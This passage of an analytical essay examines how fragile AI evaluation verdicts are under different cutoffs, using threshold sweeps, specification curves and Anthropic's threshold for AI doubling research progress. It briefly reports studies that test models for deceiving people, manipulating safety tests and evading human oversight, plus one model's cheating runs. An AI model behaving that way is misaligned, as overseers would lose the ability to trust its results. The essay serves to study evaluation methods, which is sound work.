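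Some later verdicts rely on comparisons between models. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not surpass the company's most capable one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. A comparison avoids the problem of saturated tests as long as the tests can still distinguish the two models, but any error in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the verdict on Opus 5.

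### METR's review and the case for expert judgement

In May 2026, METR published a review of one of these judgements. Anthropic had concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone.

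METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people are bad at judging this kind of thing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully, a question that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses.

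The missing answer makes little difference to the statistics. If none of 16 people say yes, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say yes is 17%. With 15 people, it is 18%. The larger uncertainty is whether staff opinions are a good guide to what the model can do, and a bigger survey would not resolve that. The mistake matters mostly because someone reading only the report could not have spotted it. METR had access to material that Anthropic had not published.

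METR was persuaded by evidence from after the release, including the results of its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. This evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model. A developer that releases a model on weak evidence and turns out to be right may wrongly release the next one on the same basis.

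METR's reasoning also shows the value of expert judgement, because no fixed cutoff would have determined how much weight to give to three months without reports of automated research. Experts can also notice when a test has stopped measuring the right thing, as Anthropic did with its short research tasks. If Anthropic had mechanically applied its cutoff of 0.6, a difference of 0.004 would have decided whether Opus 4.5 counted as a possible replacement for a human researcher.

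The drawback is that outsiders can't work out how the verdict would change if the evidence were slightly different. They can see that Opus 4.5 would have been below a cutoff of 0.61, but they can't tell whether Anthropic would still have passed the model if three of the 18 staff had said it could do a junior researcher's job, because the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer weigh all the evidence together. The experts who tested Opus 4 for Deloitte had no fixed cutoff. Their reports contributed to the decision to apply ASL-3, which was probably right, but readers can't tell how much milder those reports would have had to be for Opus 4 to stay at ASL-2.

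## Threshold sweeps and other ways to show how firm a verdict is

In a threshold sweep, the evaluator keeps the scores fixed and applies the pass rule at each cutoff that someone could reasonably have chosen. Outsiders can recalculate the verdict this way when a developer publishes both its scores and its cutoffs.

Anthropic published enough data for a threshold sweep on the two virology tasks it gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, and Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Anthropic's own lower and higher cutoffs for these tasks were 50% and 80%.

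| Cutoff | Tasks on which Sonnet 4 reaches it | Tasks on which Opus 4 reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

If a model must score below the cutoff on both tasks to pass, Sonnet 4 passes at any cutoff above 63.5% and Opus 4 at any cutoff above 83%. Sonnet 4's verdict changes a little under halfway from the lower of Anthropic's two cutoffs to the higher. On these tasks alone, whether it passes depends on where in that range the danger begins.

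### Stable rankings and unstable verdicts

A sweep can also vary a threshold inside the scoring. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, gave 11 AI models 1,052 scenarios that might tempt a model to deceive people, manipulate a safety test or get around human oversight. The scenarios test for tendencies rather than dangerous capabilities, but the threshold works in the same way. For each scenario, another AI model checks for a list of warning signs, and the risk score is the weighted share it finds. A score above 0.3 counts as a detection.

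Kumarage and colleagues moved that threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. The order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.95 between any two thresholds, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the detection rates fell steadily, from 48.2% to 2.9% for glm-5, the safest model at every threshold, and from 89.6% to 51.3% for its predecessor, glm-4.7.

If a developer would accept a detection rate of up to 20%, glm-5 fails at a threshold of 0.1 and passes at 0.5, even though it ranks first at both. The older model fails throughout. A stable ranking is good evidence that one model is safer than another, but it doesn't show that either is safe enough. A comparison with an older model may also hold at every threshold even if the original verdict on the older model changes with the threshold.

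Kumarage and colleagues found no natural gap in the scores at which to set a threshold, and they call the choice "inherently normative". They used 0.3 partly because it separated the models most clearly, with 58 points between the best and the worst. That is a good reason if the aim is to rank models, but it has no bearing on how much risk is acceptable. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend looking at several thresholds.

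The exact rates in the sweep are doubtful. The sweep gives 2.9% as the share of scenarios in which glm-5 scored above 0.5, but in the paper's main results 5% of scenarios gave it a score above about 0.71. The paper also names Qwen3-235B as the riskiest model at every threshold, although its figures for glm-4.7 are slightly higher at 0.1 and 0.5. The steady fall in rates as the threshold rises is probably more reliable than any single rate.

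### Stability intervals

A stability interval is the range of cutoffs over which a verdict stays the same. Its two endpoints give the same information as a very fine sweep. For the model in the first section, which passed at every cutoff above 47%, the interval runs from 47% to 100%. The upper end doesn't matter in practice, so the useful figure is the distance from the chosen cutoff to the nearer end, which is 3 points for this model.

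A rule that uses confidence intervals produces three ranges of cutoffs instead of two. In Epstein's test of Australian medical rules, where higher scores are better, the leading model passes at any cutoff below 87.1%, fails at any cutoff above 96.0% and is undecided in between.

A sweep that tries only a few cutoffs can miss one of these ranges. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for checking medical AI systems before hospitals use them. One of its tests measures how often a system's decision changes when someone records the same patient's data slightly differently. The default limit on that rate is 5%. When Bellibatlu and colleagues varied the limit, the verdict was "fail" from 2.5% to 5% and "pass" at 7.5% and 10%.

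The sweep tested no limit just under 7%, where the verdict would have been inconclusive, so the verdict appears to switch directly from fail to pass. The confidence interval reached up to 7.0%, and the framework's rule returns "inconclusive" whenever the limit is inside the interval. Publishing the ends of the interval would have shown which limits gave an inconclusive verdict.

A stability interval also shows only the effect of changing the cutoff. The model that succeeded in 5% of single attempts was 15 points below its cutoff, but it exceeded it once the evaluator counted its best of ten attempts. A verdict with a long interval can therefore still be wrong because the test was poorly chosen or there was too little elicitation.

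### Counting failures as the margin grows

The safety margin is a choice, just as the cutoff is, and most verdicts depend on more than one test. A margin-versus-failure curve plots how many tests a model would fail as the required margin grows. A test counts as failed if its cutoff minus the model's score is no larger than the margin.

Suppose a model falls short of the cutoffs on five tests by 3, 6, 9, 15 and 30 points.

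| Required margin | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 |
| 5 points | 1 |
| 10 points | 3 |
| 20 points | 4 |
| 35 points | 5 |

If one failure is enough to trigger safeguards, the verdict flips at a margin of 3. If a majority of tests must fail, it flips at 9. If the developer clears any model that lacks at least one essential skill, all five tests must fail to trigger safeguards, and the verdict flips at 30. In general, a rule that requires k failures flips at the kth smallest gap.

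With these gaps, raising the margin from 10 points to 20 doesn't change the verdict under any of the three rules. Debating how to combine the tests would be more useful than debating which of those two margins to use.

The table is less informative than the list of gaps because it shows only that the first failure comes somewhere between 0 and 5 points. The curve also doesn't show which tests fail, and it counts a failure on a minor test the same as one on a crucial test.

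A more serious problem is that a 3-point gap on one test may be stronger evidence than a 15-point gap on another. Suppose the first test has 1,000 questions, the second has 12 tasks, and the model scores near 50% on both. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 1.6 points on the first test and 14 on the second. The 3-point gap is then nearly two standard errors, while the 15-point gap is only about one. An evaluator can account for this by plotting the gaps in standard errors. If weak elicitation is the main worry, dividing each gap by the points that extra elicitation added on that test makes more sense.

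A developer might instead average the gaps, but the verdict then depends heavily on the test the model passed most easily. The average here is 12.6 points, which meets a 10-point margin. Without the test the model passed by 30 points, the average drops to 8.25 and the model fails.

Oh (2026) measures this kind of dependence with a "breakdown point" in *Position*, a paper on claims that an AI model is the best available. The breakdown point is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would reverse a ranking, and Oh treats a ranking as fragile if that share is 20% or less. The averaged verdict would also count as fragile by this standard, because removing one test in five reverses it.

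"Margin-versus-failure curve" is a descriptive label, not a standard term. None of the developers' reports discussed so far appears to include such a curve, but anyone can draw one if a developer publishes a score and a cutoff for every test. Nobody can draw it for OpenAI's verdict on Astra or Google's on Gemini 3 Pro in cybersecurity, because neither company gave a numeric cutoff for the dangerous level.

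### The threshold flip rate

There is one verdict per model, but the test behind it may involve hundreds of smaller yes-or-no classifications. RISED includes a measure of how many of these change, the threshold flip rate. If τ₀ is the threshold in use and τ is another one, then

threshold flip rate = (cases classified differently at τ and τ₀) ÷ (all cases)

Moving a threshold changes the verdict only for cases with scores between the old and new thresholds. For example, if 80 of 1,000 patients have risk scores between 0.5 and 0.6, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes whether those 80 patients, or 8% of the total, are flagged.

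By default, Bellibatlu and colleagues try 17 thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90. They require the largest flip rate to be at most 10%, and at most 15% of patients to have scores within 0.05 of the threshold in use. The largest flip rate was 49.1% in a hospital diabetes dataset with 99,492 records and 64.2% in a 2024 health survey used to predict heart disease.

Those figures are less alarming than they look, because a flip rate depends on the range of thresholds tested and this range is very wide. A hospital that flags patients at 0.5 is unlikely to consider 0.1. A system could meet the 10% limit over the full range only if nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, or if the threshold in use was near one end and most scores lay beyond it. The software also reports the flip rate between 0.30 and 0.70, which is more relevant to most decisions.

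The flip rate can be applied to AI safety tests by treating each scenario as a case. In Kumarage and colleagues' test, raising the threshold can only remove detections, so the flip rate equals the fall in the detection rate. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 gives a flip rate of 45.3% for glm-5 and 38.3% for glm-4.7.

With a limit of 20% on detections, the verdict on glm-5 changes over that range, but the verdict on glm-4.7 stays the same even though hundreds of classifications change. Conversely, a flip rate of only 1% can turn a fail into a pass if a model's detection rate is 20.5%. The flip rate is therefore a good measure of how much the underlying results depend on the threshold, but the evaluator still has to recalculate the verdict to see whether it changes.

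### A sweep of a published rule

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, published both a numerical rule and the results needed to vary it. The study asked whether scores on safety tests change when a model works inside a scaffold, the software that organises its work. Six models took four tests, which covered bias, truthfulness, the tendency to refuse the wrong requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They answered directly and through three scaffolds:

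- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools.
- The multi-agent scaffold adds a second copy of the model as a critic.
- Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each one, and combines the answers.

Gringras analysed 60,112 of 62,808 records after exclusions. Under a rule fixed before the data came in, a scaffold counts as making no meaningful difference if the 90% confidence interval for the change in score is entirely within 2 points of zero. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision, and listed 1, 3 and 5 points as alternatives. These tests do not measure dangerous capabilities. Widening the margin also makes the rule easier to pass, which is the opposite of how a safety margin works.

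Four tests and three scaffolds give 12 comparisons. A comparison passes when its whole interval lies within the margin on either side of zero. For example, the interval for the multi-agent scaffold on the refusal test runs from −1.24 to +0.28, so that comparison passes at any margin above 1.24 points. Finding this cutoff for all 12 gives the sweep.

| Margin | Comparisons that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 of 12 |
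| 2 points (the rule) | 4 of 12 |
| 3 points | 5 of 12 |
| 5 points | 6 of 12 |
| 10 points | 11 of 12 |

The total of four holds only for margins between 1.70 and 2.07 points. Map-reduce on the sycophancy test misses the 2-point margin by 0.07 of a point. But seven of the 12 verdicts are the same at a margin of 1 point as at 5, so a reader can rely on them without deciding whether 2 points was the right choice. One of the seven, map-reduce on the truthfulness test, would pass only with a margin of more than 20 points.

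When Gringras combines the four tests, map-reduce lowers scores by 7.3 points, and the other two scaffolds lower them by less than one point. The verdict that those two make no meaningful difference holds at any margin above about 1.4 points, which includes all but the strictest of the alternative margins Gringras lists.

A threshold sweep of an average cannot reveal differences that cancel out. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy result by only about a quarter of a point, which would count as no meaningful difference at a margin of 3 points. But with map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted flattery 16.8 points less often, while Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often. The average would badly mislead someone deploying either model, whatever the margin.

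### Specification curves

All of these methods vary one number. The result may also depend on which models the analyst includes, how the analyst scores unreadable answers, and many other choices. Varying these one at a time can miss combinations that change the result.

In Oh's paper, a comparison between two models counts as fragile if the leader fails any of three tests: its lead must be more than negligible, it must win on more than 60% of tasks, and the ranking must hold when a fifth of the datasets are removed. When Oh loosened each threshold in turn, keeping the other two at their usual settings, the share of fragile comparisons stayed above 30% on a well-known knowledge test and above 50% in the analysis of ten benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the finding does not depend on one strict threshold. But because failing a single test makes a comparison fragile, loosening all three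 thresholds together could lower the share further.

A specification curve varies the choices together. The analyst lists each choice and its reasonable options, recomputes the result for every combination, and plots the results from smallest to largest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. Gringras used three sets of tests, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, which gives 18 specifications.

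Map-reduce significantly lowered safety scores in all 18 specifications. A broader, exploratory curve varied nine choices, giving 384 specifications, 256 of which included map-reduce. The drop was significant in 233 of those 256 (91%), so the conclusion depends little on which specification is used.

In the main analysis, the multi-agent scaffold slightly lowered safety scores, by 0.8 points, but in the exploratory curve, 74.2% of specifications showed a significant improvement. An analyst who reported only one specification could have presented the scaffold as either harmful or helpful. METR's three ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs amount to a very small specification curve, and they too could support opposite verdicts.

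These percentages are not probabilities. The specifications reuse most of the same data, so 233 out of 256 is much weaker evidence than 233 separate confirmations would be. An analyst can also raise or lower the share by adding options that nobody would seriously defend.

A specification curve covers only the choices that the analyst thought to vary. Gringras listed 29 choices in advance and planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but ran far fewer. The curve also did not vary the method of calculating errors. The first version of the 18-specification plot calculated them without accounting for repeated questions, and correcting this changed 13 of the plot's 54 results from non-significant to significant.

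The method also cannot catch a mistake that affects every specification. In a side experiment, Gringras's scoring program took a capital letter standing alone as the model's answer, so when a reply began with "I can determine that", it recorded the answer as "I". Correcting this error reduced the gap between two software packages from 48 points to 15. The specification curve did not reveal the error, which Gringras found by reading the raw answers.

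The choice of test explained 15.1% of the variation in results, compared with 0.5% for the choice of scaffold. Model rankings also changed from one test to another. In a smaller experiment with five models, GPT-5.2 had the worst score on multiple-choice questions about bias and the best on those about sycophancy. When the models answered the sycophancy questions in their own words, Opus 4.6 came first.

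Gringras's first account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, went further and claimed that safety rankings "reverse completely" depending on the benchmark. It put the reliability of any overall safety score at 0.000, on a scale where 1 means a model's relative position would stay the same with other tests and scaffolds.

The October 2026 revision dropped 2,696 records, including 2,000 from the wrong Gemini model, and the estimated reliability of the combined score rose to 0.251. Leaving out the sycophancy test raises it to 0.58. The 95% interval for the main estimate runs from 0 to 0.879, so five models are too few to tell whether a combined score would be nearly useless or very good. The revised results no longer support the strong claim about complete reversal, but reporting each test separately still makes sense because nobody has shown that the combined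 score is reliable.

### Choosing the range and the line

A change of verdict in a threshold sweep matters only if it happens at a cutoff that someone could defend. A wide enough sweep will change the verdict on almost any model, because every model fails at a cutoff of 0% and almost every model passes at 100%.

The evaluator therefore needs a reason for where the range starts and ends. The ends could be the lowest and highest figures that specialists proposed, or the scores of different groups of experts. If the cutoff comes from a tolerated level of risk, the range may have to be very wide. In Duvenaud's sabotage example, the cutoff changed about tenfold depending on the tolerated risk, so a sweep of a few points on either side of the cutoff would be far too narrow.

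A threshold sweep moves some of the judgement from choosing a cutoff to choosing a range. A developer can choose a narrow range to make a verdict look firm, and a critic can choose a wide one to make it look weak. But people often find it easier to agree on a range than on a single number. Two specialists who prefer cutoffs of 45% and 55% might both accept that anything from 40% to 60% is defensible.

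A developer could also use a sweep to pick the threshold that gives the result it wants, especially if the sweep stays private. After seeing the results for glm-5, it could adopt a threshold of 0.5 and report a detection rate of 2.9%. Publishing the whole sweep makes this harder, because readers can see that the detection rate is 48.2% at the other end of the range. The developer should also choose the main cutoff and the range before seeing any scores. Gringras similarly argues that claiming two results are equivalent requires a margin registered in advance.

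The most practical objection is that a developer still needs a single cutoff to decide whether to release a model. The simplest answer is to treat a verdict that changes within the defensible range of cutoffs as "not ruled out" and apply the safeguards. This is cautious, but if the range is wide, many safe models will get safeguards they don't need.

A less blunt method is to give each cutoff a probability. Suppose specialists think the danger is equally likely to begin at 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 60%, and a model scores 42%. Ignoring errors in the score, the model passes at four of the five cutoffs, so there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are again needed when the chance of danger is above 10%, so this model needs them despite passing at most cutoffs. If a miss is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25% and the model doesn't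 need safeguards. The probabilities and the relative harm of a miss are also judgements, but a reader who disagrees can put in different numbers and see whether the decision changes.

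## Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of AI progress

Most of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy are described only in words, but the one for automated research includes a number. Anthropic considers it met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. On 10 November 2026, the company told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. METR's estimates that autumn put the speed-up at a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, and its main benchmark figure was just under 2, so the same evidence could support either verdict.

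### What counts as a doubling

The current threshold, defined in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (effective 8 July 2026), concerns AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. In 2025, Anthropic had used the job of a junior researcher as its standard. For now, it assesses only AI research, because that is easier to measure than the other fields and because faster AI progress could soon bring about the dangers in those fields too.

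Anthropic's models could meet the threshold through full substitution, which means being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (defined by Anthropic as within a factor of five). The 2026 dispute was about the other way to meet it, "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires it to "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double each of two baseline rates. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The second is the fastest progress it has observed without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, and it must seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

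Progress has doubled when one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year of doubled progress brings 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth. A speed-up by a factor of a multiplies effective compute by 9^a in a year, so 1.9 gives 65-fold growth and 1.97 gives 76-fold. Both are fairly close to 81, given how imprecise measurements of effective compute are.

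The definition sets a lower standard of proof for the cause of a doubling than for the doubling itself. Anthropic has to determine that it sees or expects a doubling, but AI's role in causing it only has to be plausible. A speed-up can therefore meet the threshold despite serious doubt about its cause, though perhaps not if there is serious doubt about its size.

### The estimate for July

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. According to Benzinga (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

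METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. The company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

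Leading indicators are signs of faster research that appear before the resulting models are benchmarked. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR had recommended that Anthropic report more such evidence, since benchmark scores are available only after the research is finished.

The figure of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but a safety margin of 0.03 would turn the pass into a fail, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Anthropic had accepted an equally small gap before, when Opus 4.5 reached 1.97 against a threshold of 2 in the virus-protocol trial.

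In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These views are compatible because the threshold is only an early warning.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. Someone who put the chance at 30%, for example, would lean that way and still consider a crossing plausible. Under the precautionary rule that Anthropic followed in 2025, a 30% chance would have been ample reason to apply safeguards, since the company could hardly have called its models "sufficiently far below" the threshold.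 Under version 3.4, it could reasonably conclude that it had not yet determined whether the threshold had been crossed.

### The estimate for October

On the same day, METR published a second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The figure of 1.97 was for July and came from Anthropic's own data, whereas this report gave METR's own estimate of the pace in October.

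Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

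Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it can still track progress after models have saturated some of them.

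| METR's estimate for October | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | About 2 |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes the cutoff of 2, so a developer that required the whole interval to be on one side of the cutoff would have to report "not ruled out" on this evidence alone. It would get a clear answer only if the cutoff were below 1.5 or above 2.8. The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include.

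### The index and the models

A doubling on an index is a doubling of progress only if each point represents the same amount of progress, which may not be true here, as with time horizons. If a point gained in the past year represented only two-thirds as much progress as a point gained earlier, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.3.

Placing models on the scale requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR tried other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores give little basis for choosing between an estimate well below the threshold and one well above it.

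*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, redraws METR's chart and gives the recent trend as 29 index points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, as in the main estimate, then the earlier rate was about 15 points a year and a doubling would have required about 30.5, so the recent trend falls short by roughly 1.5 points. Two of the unreleased models on the chart share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. The scores within the pairs differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, slightly more than the shortfall.

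The choice of models also affects whether the speed-up looks permanent. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding recent unreleased models makes that harder to argue. It also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9. The figure in the late-September system card for Opus 5.5 had been "at least" 1.5.

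dprkay accepts that a jump alone can't explain the data, but finds that a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. As a rough illustration, a single gain of 4 points plus a steady 25 points a year would also add up to 29 points over the year. The jump would not recur, so the continuing speed-up would be about 1.6, too little to meet the threshold.

Including other companies' models lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is an error and the lower figure is probably more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading and favour the higher figure.

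All of these estimates also concern tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how well they apply to more complex work. But Anthropic's definition refers to AI capabilities in aggregate. If models are improving more slowly at open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, an index that included such work would show a smaller speed-up.

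### The baseline

METR's baseline is an average over the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's definition refers to the fastest sustained progress without significant AI help. METR noted that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If the company's fastest run of three generations had gained 18 points a year, instead of the average of 15, the current 29 points a year would be a speed-up of 1.6 times. But AI may already have been helping by 2025. If progress without it would have been 13 points a year, the speed-up would be 2.2 times.

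News coverage was imprecise about the baseline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Taken literally, "a year earlier" means November 2025, when progress on METR's trend line had already reached the faster rate, so the line shows no speed-up since then.

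It is harder to decide whose past progress should count. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page that dates from 2024, that the best scores on Epoch's original index also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, appeared at that time. The change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic had a similar doubling about a year later, so nostalgebraist suspects that the late-2025 acceleration came from Anthropic adopting the same training advance late.

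The verdict could depend on whose past progress is the baseline. Anthropic's definition refers to the fastest progress "we've observed", which could mean its own progress or the whole industry's. nostalgebraist puts Anthropic's current pace only somewhat above the one OpenAI reached in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain the change in pace. By that estimate, Anthropic's current pace is nowhere near double OpenAI's 2024 pace.

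In part of its answer, METR accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but judges that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. Anthropic took a similar view in its August report. The continued pace is weak evidence for this on its own, since by nostalgebraist's account OpenAI's faster pace also continued, without much help from AI. METR may well have had better evidence, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this judgement, so readers can't tell how well it answers the objection.

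### AI's share of the speed-up

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Anthropic's staff, however, disagreed among themselves about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

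Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. Training compute goes into building the models themselves, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

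If labour and research compute both quadruple, progress quadruples too. Labour accounts for 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for the other 45%, so an analyst who ignores the increase in compute will attribute too much of the gain to AI.

On one reading of the definition, none of this matters much, because the doubling only has to be plausibly and "substantially" due to automation, and 40% is arguably substantial. The company may also have bought the extra computing power because AI had made computing power more useful, in which case AI was indirectly responsible for that part of the gain too.

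AI's share of the speed-up matters a great deal if the baseline is the rate of progress Anthropic would expect today without AI's help, because that rate includes the gains from hiring and extra computing power. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.18 times the old rate, so AI has raised it by a factor of only about 1.6. If AI's share is 50%, the factor is about 1.3. With an 80% share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be double what it would be without AI.

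Anthropic probably did not intend such a strict test. If AI alone had to double the pace, there would be little reason to ask separately whether AI was substantially responsible. The looser reading, in which the expected rate is a forecast from earlier trends, fits the whole definition better. But the wording allows both readings, and the strict one gives a clear pass with METR's central figures.

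### Cotra's case that Anthropic had crossed the line

On 6 November, a day after METR's reports came out, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra applied the definition directly, arguing that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing acceleration.

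This reading is fair, but it depends on several of the choices above. It treats METR's "about twice" as a doubling. It also relies on Cotra's summary of the rule, which compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much and omits the rate Anthropic would expect today without AI. The words "observe or expect" make the conclusion easier to defend, because someone who starts from a speed-up of 1.9 needs to expect only about 5% more to reach a doubling.

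Cotra also explains why doubling AI progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold total. Doubling that pace means making two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold total. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress. Cotra allows for other assumptions and uses a range of two to three times the normal rate.

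Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Tripling that progress then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that by now AI may have to make researchers about ten times as productive to sustain the faster pace.

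In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A developer that mistook the staff's speed-up for the speed-up in AI progress would report a factor of 12 instead of about 2.

### The filings and the Mythos 5.2 system card

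Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant describing its risks to investors. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Zinner traces the changes:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had failed to identify one in time in the past. By this version, it was also warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated research.
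- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before the final change. In the system card, it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

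The two statements can both be true because a system card covers one model, while the rate of progress depends on a series of models and on how the company uses them. Mythos 5.2 might help researchers build its successor faster, but the gain will show up in benchmarks only once the successor exists. Anthropic could therefore decide that it had not observed a doubling with Mythos 5.2 and still expect one from later models.

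The evidence probably didn't change much overnight, but Anthropic was answering a different question, and under version 3.4 an expected doubling is enough. Someone who read only the system card would have learned that the newest model was below the threshold, but not that the company was about to announce that the threshold had been met. Anthropic did write in the card that it planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November verdict in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

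A good reason to count expectations is that, as Anthropic acknowledged in the filing, much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A developer that waited for benchmarks to confirm a doubling would apply safeguards to research it had already finished.

The definition doesn't specify how soon the doubling must come or how likely it must be. A company that thinks AI will eventually automate research could be said to expect a doubling already, while one that requires near certainty about the next model might wait until the doubling had happened. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

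### What readers cannot check

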